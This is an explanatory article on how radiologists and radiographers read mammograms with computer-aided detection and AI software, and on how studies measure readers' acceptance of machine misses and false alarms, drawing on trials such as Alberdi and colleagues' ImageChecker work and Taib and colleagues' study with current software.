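# Reader experience and the acceptance of machine errors in computer-aided detection

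## How radiologists read images with a machine's help

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks places on a medical image where disease may be present. A human *reader* still interprets the image and decides what happens to the patient. CAD entered clinical use in the late 1990s, chiefly for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and deep-learning systems now do similar work. All of these systems make mistakes, which sometimes cause readers to make errors they would have avoided alone. For more than twenty years, researchers have studied which readers do this and whether experience protects them. Much of their evidence comes from breast screening.

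### From image to recall

In England the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a mammogram every three years from the age of 50 up to 71. A radiographer takes four X-rays, two views of each breast. Later a reader compares the images with any from the woman's last visit and looks for signs that call for further tests. In a study of the screening service in Aberdeen, an average read took 59 seconds (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). If the reader sees nothing worrying, the programme invites the woman again in three years. If something looks suspicious, the reader may *recall* her for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle, to find out whether she has cancer.

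In NHS breast screening, two trained readers look at every set of images, according to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016). If they disagree, the case goes to *arbitration*, where a third reader or a small panel decides. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* estimates that this *double reading* raises the number of cancers found by about 10 per cent. Most organised programmes in Europe work in a similar way. In the United States, a single radiologist typically reads the images, and about 10 to 12 per cent of women are recalled per round, compared with roughly 3 to 7 per cent in European programmes, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

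Very few of the women screened for breast cancer have it. The programme invites them because of their age rather than symptoms, so nearly everyone who comes is well. If they attended the previous round, any cancer visible then has, with luck, already been found and treated. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the English programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000. Programmes that screen every two years find fewer per round, typically around 5 per 1,000. Under the NHS programme's *Guidance on reporting breast images from home*, a reader must read at least 5,000 cases a year. At the English rate, these would include about 45 cancers, or roughly one per working week.

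Even careful readers recall many more women without cancer than women with it. In Aberdeen, routine double reading recalled about 45 women in every 1,000 and found cancer in about 10 of them.

Two measures describe how well a reader or a whole programme does: *sensitivity*, the share of women with cancer whom the readers recall, and *specificity*, the share of healthy women whom they do not. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody knows at the time which cancers the readers missed. Researchers have to wait for *interval cancers*, which come to light between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted these cancers in MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Ordinary double reading there had a sensitivity of 73.8 per cent and a specificity of 98.5 per cent.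 Because healthy women are so numerous, a drop of one percentage point in specificity would mean about ten more needless recalls per 1,000 women, which is more than the number of cancers among them.

Many studies record radiologists' judgments using BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, instead of a yes or no. American radiologists use this scale to state how suspicious an image is and what should happen next. The current version appears in the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

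| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not stated | Recall for more imaging, or comparison with earlier images |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Biopsy |
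| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Not stated | Treatment |

Category 4 is so wide that radiologists divide it into 4A, 4B and 4C, with boundaries at 10 and 50 per cent. Experimenters who need a yes-or-no answer must pick a cut-off on the scale, and some count category 3 and above as a recall.

### What the machine adds

The R2 ImageChecker was the leading computer-aided detection (CAD) product for mammography around 2000, and later spread widely in American clinics. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it on 26 June 1998. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) describes a system that marks regions of a routine mammogram for the radiologist's attention after the first reading. These marks are called *prompts*.

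A prompt marks a place on the image for the reader to examine. The ImageChecker's makers left it to the reader to judge whether what was there was malignant. American regulation still makes the same distinction. The rule for this class of device, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, covers software that directs a clinician's attention and excludes software meant to sort patients, recommend a diagnosis or replace the radiologist's review.

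The case for such a tool rested on the hope that it would help readers find cancers they would otherwise overlook. In a British trial of the ImageChecker, 50 readers working without the machine made 2,994 decisions about women with cancer and got 741 of them wrong. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) calculated that the machine had correctly prompted the cancer in 314 of the wrong decisions. Readers who acted on every correct prompt and were not misled by the wrong ones would have avoided more than two-fifths of the errors.

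Early evaluations put the ImageChecker's sensitivity at around 90 per cent, with an average of 2.06 prompts per case, as Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) note in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. A machine's sensitivity is the share of cancers that it prompts in the right place. The figure depends heavily on the cases. In the British trial, which deliberately included cancers that readers had missed at screening, the machine missed about 30 per cent.

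At roughly two prompts per case, the machine would produce about 2,060 prompts for every 1,000 women screened. At the English rate, only nine of those women would have cancer. Even if the machine marked all nine tumours on both views, that would account for 18 prompts, and more than 99 per cent of the prompts would not mark a cancer.

Current deep-learning systems usually outline a suspicious area and give it a score. MammoScreen 4, whose regulatory filing Innolitics also reproduces, scores each finding, breast and case from one to ten, so it offers a kind of judgement, whereas the ImageChecker marked only a location. The newer systems can also interrupt the reader less. One product shows only findings that score five or more by default, and displays the rest on request. In Aberdeen the software suggested recall for 14.6 per cent of examinations, whereas the ImageChecker placed at least one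 prompt on 59 to 77 per cent of the healthy cases in the British trial. These figures measure somewhat different things, but the gap is large. Because the newer systems score whole examinations, a clinic can also use them to decide who reads each examination.

Software can help radiologists substantially. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, reproduce the mammogram of a 71-year-old woman with an invasive cancer. Four of 14 radiologists recalled her when reading without the software, and 11 of 14 did when they could see its outline and score. Under the paper's recommendations, issued for the European Society of Breast Imaging, radiologists may overrule the software without giving a reason in the report.

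### Who looks first

*Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes the procedure for reading with the ImageChecker. The reader first interprets the mammogram as usual, then switches on the prompts, checks whether any of them marks something overlooked, and revises the first opinion if necessary. A reader who follows this order forms an opinion before seeing the machine's output. In the British trial, the films hung on a viewer and the prompts were printed on paper, so keeping to the order depended partly on the reader's discipline.

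In *concurrent* reading, the machine's marks are available from the start, as with MammoScreen 4. The reader alone makes the decision, but might never form an opinion independent of the machine's output.

In *triage*, the software sorts the examinations before anyone reads them. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe how MASAI did this. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 went to one reader without the software's marks, those scoring 8 or 9 went to one reader with the marks, and those scoring 10 went to two readers with the marks. A person still read every examination. Other designs let the software clear the lowest-scoring examinations unread, which in simulations on past data removed between 20 and 70 per cent of examinations from the readers' pile. A few also automatically recall the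 women with the highest scores. Triage can influence readers even when the screen shows no marks, since they may be able to infer an examination's score from the pile it arrives in.

A programme with double reading can also replace one of its two readers with the machine. The remaining human reads independently, and a second human arbitrates if the two results differ. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this arrangement on the past examinations of 50,000 women from two NHS centres, with 22 readers working through the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The first reader cannot copy the machine's mistakes because they never see its output, but the arbiter might.

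The Aberdeen service kept both human readers and withheld the software's result until they had finished. A case went to further human review only if the software flagged it for recall and the readers had not. This happened to 1,345 of 10,889 women. The reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer.

### Machine misses and machine false alarms

A *machine miss* is a cancer that the software leaves unmarked. Suppose a woman has a small tumour in her left breast. The software misses it if it places no mark on any of her four images, or if it places only one, on a harmless calcified artery in her right breast. The reader sees unmarked images in the first case but has a false mark to examine and dismiss in the second. Researchers who study CAD count the machine as correct on a cancer if any mark falls on the tumour, however many stray marks surround it.

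A *machine false alarm* is a prompt or raised suspicion score where there is no disease, such as a mark on a healthy woman's old surgical scar. The Aberdeen reviewers recorded why they rejected the software's suggestions. In just over half of the cases, the mammograms showed no notable change from earlier ones. In another 30 per cent, the marked area looked benign. Calcified blood vessels and surgical scars explained some of the rest.

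Readers using the ImageChecker saw false alarms all day long but rarely encountered a machine miss, because cancers are rare. At 9 cancers per 1,000 women and a sensitivity of 90 per cent, a reader with 5,000 cases a year would come across four or five misses. Nothing on the screen would distinguish these cases from those of the thousands of healthy women. A reader therefore gets constant practice at dismissing false prompts but almost none at catching misses, and may not learn of a miss until an interval cancer turns up.

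### Readers, and four meanings of "experience"

Radiologists are doctors who specialise in imaging, and some of them specialise in the breast. Breast clinicians are other doctors who work in breast care. Radiographers take the images, and in the NHS those with further training also read them. Since 2016 the most senior radiographers have been able to arbitrate. Some studies also include trainees. The British trial had 30 consultant radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians, because its sponsors wanted to know whether a less qualified reader using CAD could replace a radiologist as second reader.

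When people say that an "experienced" reader will resist the machine's mistakes, "experienced" could mean any of four things. *Seniority* is years in practice or professional grade. *Measured skill* is how often the reader is right. The NHS has data on this for individual readers, and its *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* makes recall rates, cancer detection rates and discrepant cancers part of each reader's annual appraisal. *Specialism* is whether the reader works mainly on this kind of image. *Familiarity with the machine* is how long the reader has used the software and how well they know how it tends to behave.

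A reader's experience can mean years in practice, number of mammograms read or familiarity with CAD, and a reader may have much of one and little of another. A consultant with twenty years in general radiology may read few mammograms, while a radiographer three years out of training may have read 15,000 and still never have used CAD. A study that records only years in practice cannot distinguish between these kinds of experience.

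Employers in many fields now have to choose people to check what software produces, including the work of AI agents. They usually cannot tell how often a checker wrongly agreed with the software, because nobody establishes the right answer afterwards. In breast screening, a biopsy or a clear result at the next round generally establishes it. Researchers can also give the same readers the same images with and without the machine and count the decisions that changed. The British trial did this with 180 cases, leaving at least a week between readings.

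## What counts as accepting a machine error, and how it is measured

*Acceptance of a machine error* means a wrong decision that matches the machine's and that the reader would not have made without it. If the software leaves a small tumour unmarked and the reader does not recall the woman, both have made the same mistake, but the tumour may have been so faint that the reader would have missed it anyway. A reader can see an image for the first time only once, so researchers have to estimate what the reader would have decided alone.

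### Automation bias and its relatives

Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term *automation bias* for the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. Skitka described two kinds of resulting error in *Automation*, a report for NASA. An *omission error* is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A *commission error* is following the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite contradictory information. In breast screening, a reader who overlooks a tumour because they take the absence of prompts as a sign of health makes an omission error. A reader who recalls a healthy woman because the software marked an old surgical scar makes a commission error if they would have dismissed the scar without the mark.

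Skitka tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, the aided students still did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94 per cent. Skitka could not compare the two groups on commission errors, because a student without an aid has no wrong instruction to follow. Researchers can make that comparison in radiology, because readers often recall healthy women without an aid, so it is possible to count how many more they recall when the machine raises a false alarm.

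*Complacency* means checking the machine too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. A reader who is behind with the day's cases and hardly glances at the unmarked ones is complacent even if all those women are healthy, but an omission error can occur only if one of them has cancer.

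*Anchoring* means giving too much weight to a piece of information because it came first. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on show. A common measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

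The weight of advice is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely. If a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 40 per cent, the software puts it at 10 per cent, and the radiologist settles on 25 per cent, the weight of advice is 0.5. The radiologist would recall the woman at 40 or 25 per cent, so the advice has changed the estimate without causing an error. In the pathology experiment, experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own.

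These effects may not be unique to machines. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Subtracting the errors readers make alone

The *excess error rate* separates the machine's influence from the difficulty of the images. To calculate it, researchers take only the cases the machine got wrong and subtract the readers' error rate without the machine's output from their error rate with it.

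In figures that Alberdi and colleagues published in 2004, readers who used the ImageChecker missed 79 per cent of the cancers it had left unmarked, and readers who did not use it missed 54 per cent. The excess error rate is therefore 25 percentage points. Quoting the 79 per cent as the rate of acceptance would overstate the machine's effect about threefold.

Readers can lose only the cancers they would have caught without the machine. Unaided readers caught 46 per cent, so the loss of 25 points is about 54 per cent of those cancers. This proportion is often fairer than the loss in points for comparing readers of different skill. A reader who would find only 20 per cent of the cancers alone can lose at most 20 points, even by deferring to the machine completely, while one who would find 90 per cent can lose up to 90.

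Both figures rest on the assumption that, without the machine, the aided readers would have done as well as the unaided ones. They also depend on the choice of cancers. After the experiment, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, aided readers found 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers and unaided readers found 54 per cent, which makes the excess 21 points and the share lost about 39 per cent. The share lost is a net figure. If a screen free of distracting prompts helped a few readers find a tumour they would otherwise have missed, the machine caused the others to miss more cancers than the calculation shows.

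An excess error rate can also be negative. In *Automation Bias in Action*, Taib and colleagues had ten NHS readers judge 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 healthy cases on which the software raised a false alarm. Median specificity on these cases rose from 21 per cent without the software to 39 per cent with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A typical reader therefore wrongly recalled about 79 per cent of these women when working alone and about 61 per cent when using the software, an excess error rate of minus 18 points. Counting only how often readers agreed with the false alarms would have made this improvement look like harm.

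By contrast, median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent on the 14 cancers that the software missed. That is 32 percentage points more misses, or about 45 per cent of the catchable cancers if the medians can stand in for averages.

### Same readers, different readers, or no unaided reading

Taib and colleagues tested the same readers twice, so differences in skill between people cannot explain the result. But all ten read without the software first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks, including some memory of the images, would look like an effect of the software. The British trial dealt with this by randomising which condition each reader saw first. Readers are also inconsistent. In that trial, their decisions on the same case differed with and without prompts about 28 per cent of the time, and Alberdi and colleagues could not rule out that this was ordinary variation. Having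 everyone read the images twice without the software would show how often readers change their decisions anyway.

Using different readers in each arm removes the problem of memory, since nobody sees an image twice, but the groups may differ. Alberdi and colleagues added their unaided group only after the first results surprised them, so they could not assign readers at random. The aided readers also did worse on cancers that the machine had prompted correctly, where there was no machine miss to accept, catching 81 per cent against the unaided readers' 90 per cent. This gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, some of the 25-point excess may reflect a general reluctance to recall among the aided readers.

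In other experiments, readers see a suggestion with every case, right for some and wrong for others, and never read a case unaided. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category for each mammogram. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 test cases. The most experienced group rated 82.3 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong.

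That gap of about 37 points combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these radiologists would have rated 65 per cent of images correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their score by about 20 points. If they would have rated only 50 per cent correctly, the reduction was under five points. The design can show that suggestions sway readers, as long as the two sets of images are equally hard, but it cannot provide an excess error rate. Junior readers who score lower than senior readers under wrong suggestions may therefore be more deferential, or may be worse at reading those images.

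An unaided reading is a fair comparison only if it takes place under the same conditions as the aided one. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. Double reading had caught 61 per cent of these cancers in ordinary screening. In the test it caught 81 per cent without AI and 75 per cent with it. Readers evidently recall more women when cancers are common, since specificity fell from 98 per cent in screening to 67 per cent in the unaided test. The AI therefore appears to have raised sensitivity by 14 points when compared with ordinary screening, although it lowered sensitivity by six points compared with the same test without AI. With AI, the readers missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23.

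### Counting changed answers

Researchers can also ask readers for an answer before showing them the machine's output, then let them revise it. They count how often readers replace a correct first answer with the machine's wrong one. Goddard and colleagues recommended this *switching measure* in a 2012 review, which found rates of 6 to 11 per cent across several medical specialties. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7 per cent among the pathologists they studied.

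These percentages are smaller than the 25-point excess, but they have a different denominator. Rosbach and colleagues divided the harmful switches by all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had already been wrong. The rate would be higher if they had counted only the cases where a harmful switch was possible. On the other hand, the experts had given their "first answer" two weeks earlier, and some correct answers would have become wrong on a second attempt even without AI, a form of reversion to the mean.

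In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays and, in one sitting, recorded their answers before and after they saw the AI's. The AI was wrong on 15 of the X-rays, judged by the original labels, and the students' final answers agreed with it in about 398 of the 765 decisions on those images. The students changed a correct answer to a wrong one only 59 times in the whole AI-assisted session, so in at least 85 per cent of the agreements with a wrong AI, the student had given the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's.

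Switching can still be substantial, especially among beginners. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which participants' accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points after wrong AI feedback (9.6 points among the students) and rose by 13.4 points after correct feedback.

An experiment that makes readers commit to an answer before they see the machine's marks could prevent some of the omission errors it is meant to count, in which readers overlook what the machine missed. Readers who must answer first have to search the image, whereas readers who see the marks from the start may never search it properly.

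### Who decides that the machine was wrong

All of these measures need a correct answer to compare against, which researchers call the *reference standard*. If a panel of experts sets this standard after seeing the machine's output and accepts a machine miss, it records the cancer as a healthy case. A reader who agreed with the machine is scored as correct, and one who spotted the tumour is scored as raising a false alarm. The more often the panel accepts the machine's mistakes, the less often readers will appear to accept them. Biopsies and later screening rounds give breast-screening researchers some protection against this.

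Baltay and colleagues had a related problem, because their original labels came from the same public repository as the labels used to train the AI. They recruited a radiologist and two trainees, who graded the X-rays without seeing the old labels or the AI's predictions. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to label. On the other 27, students agreed with a wrong AI in 11.4 per cent of decisions under the old labels and 7.8 per cent under the new ones. On three images the panel agreed with the AI, which changed 101 decisions from over-reliance to sound agreement. On two others it disagreed with both the AI and the old label, which changed 51 decisions from sound agreement to over-reliance. The panel's members often disagreed before they conferred, so their labels may be no closer to the truth than the old ones.

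### Readers who are hard to classify

A reader who sees no prompts and moves on without looking at the films has accepted a machine error if the woman has a tumour that the reader would have found without the machine. If nobody could have seen the tumour, the reader was still careless, but the carelessness did not change the result, so it does not add to the excess error rate.

A shorter look does not always produce a worse decision. Taib and colleagues, who tracked readers' eye movements, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that false prompts received "a quicker, more superficial review" when the software was on. Yet on those same cases, the readers correctly cleared more healthy women than before. Eye-tracking measures attention, so researchers have to check separately whether decisions got worse.

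A reader may also notice a faint shadow, see that the software has left it unmarked and decide that it must be harmless. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that some of their readers did this. Skitka's definition of an omission error fits this case badly, because the reader did notice the problem. The error is better defined by the failure to act. A reader who sees a tumour but dismisses it and one who never looks at it both accept the machine's miss, and the excess error rate does not distinguish between them. They would need different remedies, though, because the first has already found the tumour and would not benefit from being told to search more carefully.

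A third reader knows how the software performs and gives sensible weight to the absence of a mark. Sometimes the woman will have cancer, and the reader will have accepted a machine error despite reasoning well. Whether that risk was reasonable depends on how strongly the absence of a mark indicates that there is no cancer.

### When silence is evidence

This example assumes a programme in which 6 women in every 1,000 have cancer, close to the detection rates in the MASAI trial. The software marks 90 per cent of cancers and leaves 30 per cent of healthy cases entirely unmarked, roughly as the ImageChecker did. For simplicity, the example also assumes that cases with missed cancers have no marks at all. The results for 100,000 women are as follows.

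| Software's output | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one mark | 540 | 69,580 | 7.7 |
| No marks | 60 | 29,820 | 2.0 |
| All cases | 600 | 99,400 | 6.0 |

A mark barely changes the odds of disease, because the software marks most healthy women too. The absence of a mark cuts the risk to a third of its earlier level, so readers who learn from this software that an unmarked case is probably normal are correct.

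A reader can also reasonably let the absence of a mark settle a borderline case. Suppose a reader judges from the films alone that a shadow has a 3 per cent chance of being cancer, and recalls women above 2 per cent. If the absence of a mark cuts the odds to a third, the chance falls to about 1 per cent and the reader can decide not to recall the woman. This works only if the software's average performance applies to shadows like this one. If the software leaves half of all faint cancers and half of all harmless faint shadows unmarked, the absence of a mark on a faint shadow gives no information about whether it is cancer.

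In the test set behind the 79 and 54 per cent figures, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. That is 333 per 1,000, more than 160 times the rate in the calculation above. The readers had used the ImageChecker in the earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that this set was different. Relying on the absence of marks badly hurt their performance in the test, but the same degree of trust might have been reasonable in a clinic. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the absence of marks influences readers, but much weaker evidence that they were irrational to rely on it.

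Deference is rational when the reader has examined the image, has good grounds for estimating how often the machine errs on similar cases, and gives its output only as much weight as that record supports. The reader should also consider that missing a cancer usually does more harm than recalling a healthy woman. A programme might decide that 2 cancers per 1,000 is too few to justify a human reading, and openly let the software clear those cases. But if the programme is paying for a human check, a reader who privately adopts the same policy is rubber-stamping, because nothing in the image can change the decision. In the example above, that reader would miss all 60 cancers that the software left unmarked, including any obvious ones.

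## How a cancer the machine misses comes to be missed by the reader

A reader and the software may miss the same tumour simply because it is faint or lies in dense tissue. When the software does contribute to the reader's mistake, the lack of a mark may lead the reader to stop searching too soon or to decide that a tumour they have found is harmless.

### Cancers that are hard for both

A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first, a property engineers call *diversity*. The argument for CAD assumes that readers and software have this property. The ImageChecker's labelling even stated that using the device as directed did not increase the potential for missed lesions.

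Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, examined how far the machine's misses overlapped with the readers' in the British trial, where 50 readers judged 60 cancers with and without the machine. They called a cancer hard if at least half of the readers missed it when working alone, and easy otherwise. The table below uses their figures for the machine and for 44 of the readers, leaving out the six most skilled, who missed somewhat fewer cancers. The last row is the product of the two miss rates within each group of cancers.

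| | Easy cancers (45) | Hard cancers (15) | All cancers (60) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Readers working alone miss | 10% | 71% | 25% |
| The machine misses | 18% | 73% | 32% |
| Both should miss | 2% | 52% | 14% |

Someone who knew only the averages might multiply 0.25 by 0.32 and expect both to miss 8 per cent of cancers. That would be right if the cancers the machine missed were no harder for readers than any others. Multiplying within each group, and weighting by the size of the group, gives a higher figure:

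(0.75 × 0.10 × 0.18) + (0.25 × 0.71 × 0.73) ≈ 0.14

Nearly all of that 14 per cent comes from the hard cancers. The raw counts that Alberdi and colleagues published in 2005 give the same overall figure. Readers working without the machine made 2,994 decisions about cancers, and in 427 of them (14 per cent) the reader missed a cancer that the machine had also missed. The readers saw no prompts for these decisions, so the overlap comes from the images and not from the machine's influence.

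According to the figures in the table, a reader working alone misses about 45 per cent of the cancers that the machine misses but only 16 per cent of those it marks, so readers get the least help with the cancers they are more likely to miss.

The calculation has two weaknesses. Povyakalo and colleagues sorted the cancers by how often these same readers missed them, which produces some of the gap between 10 and 71 per cent. But they did not use the machine's misses to sort the cancers, and the machine's two miss rates differ by nearly as much. The second weakness is that the table behind this calculation lists 41 cancers that the machine prompted correctly, but another table in the paper lists 45. With 45, multiplying the averages would give about 6 per cent instead of 8, and the assumption that the misses are unrelated would look even worse.

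### A test set in which the machine missed two cancers in three

The 25-point excess error rate on unmarked cancers comes from an experiment that Alberdi and colleagues published in 2004. Their original plan had no unaided group. They treated the reader and the machine as components of a single system, as reliability engineers do, and wanted to know how likely the reader was to fail when the machine had failed. The British trial had too few machine misses for a good estimate, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's files.

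Thirty of the women had cancer. The machine had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, placed marks only in the wrong area for 11, and placed no marks for 9. The researchers wanted readers to treat the new set as one more round of the trial, so they kept its size the same and the number of correctly marked cancers close to what readers had seen before. They did not tell readers that the machine now missed two-thirds of the cancers instead of about 30 per cent. Twenty readers from three screening centres, all of whom had taken part in the trial, read the set once with the prompts. Twelve were radiologists, seven radiographers and one a breast clinician.

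The 20 readers recalled only 52 per cent of the women with cancer, whereas average sensitivity with prompts in the trial had been 76 per cent. For seven of the nine unmarked cancers, at least 18 of the readers decided against recall, and for two of those, all 20 did. Either the lack of prompts had misled the readers or the cancers were almost impossible to detect. To find out which, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same films without prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in each group.

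| Type of case | With the machine | Without the machine | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancer, no marks (9 cases) | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% | +5 |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% | +6 |

The aided readers recalled fewer women in every row, so a general reluctance to recall may account for part of the gap. One way to allow for this is to compare the odds of recall, which are the recalls divided by the decisions not to recall. The odds in the aided group were 53 per cent lower for correctly marked cancers, 42 per cent lower for wrongly marked cancers and 69 per cent lower for unmarked cancers. The misplaced marks therefore seem to have done no extra damage. The comparison is rough because only ten cancers were correctly marked,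 but it suggests that the problem lay in cases with no marks at all.

The difficulty of the cases explained some of the low scores. Six of the most senior or experienced unaided readers looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each tumour was. For five of the cancers, at least two of these judges could not see the tumour even with a magnifying glass. Without the six cancers that were probably invisible, the gap was 21 points on the unmarked cancers and 12 on the wrongly marked ones, and both differences remained statistically significant. But four of the six excluded cancers were unmarked, so the 21-point gap is based on only five tumours.

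At least half of the judges thought that almost nobody would recall the two cancers that every aided reader missed, yet six of the unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. These unaided readers may have done so for the wrong reason. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, checked the forms that readers filled in during the British trial and found that about 13.5 per cent of recalls of women with less obvious cancers were based on a spot other than the cancer. Readers who recall freely will sometimes recall a woman with cancer by luck, and some of the sensitivity that the aided group lost may have come from such recalls.

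Ten of the 20 aided readers returned a questionnaire about the test set. Eight thought it had no more cancers than the earlier sets, although it had a few more. The machine had become much worse at finding cancer, but four of the ten thought it had missed the usual share, and five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Readers could see that there were fewer stray marks, but had no way of seeing the extra misses.

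The new set had 27 cases with no marks, compared with between seven and 13 in each set of 60 in the trial. The paper's text gives the machine's specificity on the new set as 27 per cent, which is within the trial's range, but its table shows no marks on 18 of the 30 healthy cases, or 60 per cent. Readers therefore had far more opportunities to be reassured by an absence of marks than the researchers intended.

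The experiment's main weakness is that it did not assign readers to the two groups at random. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided readers, so the comparison may understate the harm if radiologists are better at the task. Other differences between the groups could have biased the result in either direction. Because half the women had cancer and the machine missed most of the cancers, the 25-point gap does not predict how many extra cancers a screening programme would miss with the aid.

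### A smaller effect when the same readers did both

The British trial provides a better-controlled comparison, because every reader judged every case with and without the machine, in random order. Alberdi and colleagues counted the decisions that differed between the two conditions. Among the cancers the machine had missed, 89 decisions were right without the machine but wrong with it, and 73 were the reverse. Among the cancers it had marked correctly, the figures were 113 and 147. Wrong output therefore raised the odds that a changed decision was for the worse by a factor of about 1.6, a statistically significant difference.

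The net loss is small, however. Readers made roughly 750 decisions about cancers the machine had missed, and 16 more of these got worse than got better. That is an excess error rate of about two percentage points, compared with 25 for the unmarked cancers in the later experiment.

The two figures come from different kinds of miss. Each of the trial's sets contained only one or two unmarked cancers, so in most of its machine misses there were stray marks elsewhere in the images. If readers are reassured by seeing no marks at all, the trial included few cases that could show it. The two-point figure therefore probably understates the effect on unmarked cancers, while the 25-point figure may overstate it because it includes any difference between the two groups of readers.

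*Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001) reports an experiment that varied the quality of the marks. Seven radiologists looked for 57 masses and 38 clusters of calcifications in 120 cases, using five displays. One display had no marks. The other four marked either 90 or 50 per cent of the abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

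The radiologists did better with the best marks than with no marks. As the marks got worse, the radiologists did worse and missed more of the abnormalities in unmarked areas. All seven showed the same trend. Difficult images cannot explain this, since the images stayed the same while the marks changed.

False marks mattered as well as missing ones, particularly for masses. This is hard to explain if readers were weighing the evidence sensibly. The absence of a mark means less when the marks are poor, so readers who noticed the marks getting worse should have searched the unmarked areas more carefully. A simpler explanation is that false marks left readers with less attention for the rest of the image.

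### The same question with current software

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied the question with current deep-learning software. Their ten NHS readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The software, made by Lunit, marked any region it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100.

The researchers chose cases on which the software often failed. It had marked 26 cancers correctly and missed 14. It had raised false alarms on 14 healthy cases and correctly left six unmarked. When the readers used the software, they caught fewer of the cancers it had missed but cleared more of the healthy women for whom it had raised false alarms.

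Working alone, a typical reader recalled 71 per cent of the women whose cancers the software missed, and with the software, 39 per cent. For the healthy women the software wrongly flagged, recalls fell from 79 to 61 per cent. Readers could have been accepting the software's misses and rejecting its false alarms. But because they always read with the software second, growing caution about recalling women could also have produced both results.

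The drop was larger for the cancers the machine missed, which is some evidence that the absence of a mark itself had an effect. The 26 correctly marked cancers can be used to check this, because readers who had merely become reluctant to recall would have missed more of these too, while readers who were following the marks should have caught at least as many as before.

The software's scores may also explain why readers did better on false alarms. AuntMinnie reproduces the mammogram of a healthy woman in whom six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. The software placed three marks on her images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers then marked anything. A mark draws attention to a spot, but a low score also suggests that cancer is unlikely there, so these scores could have reassured a reader who was already worried.

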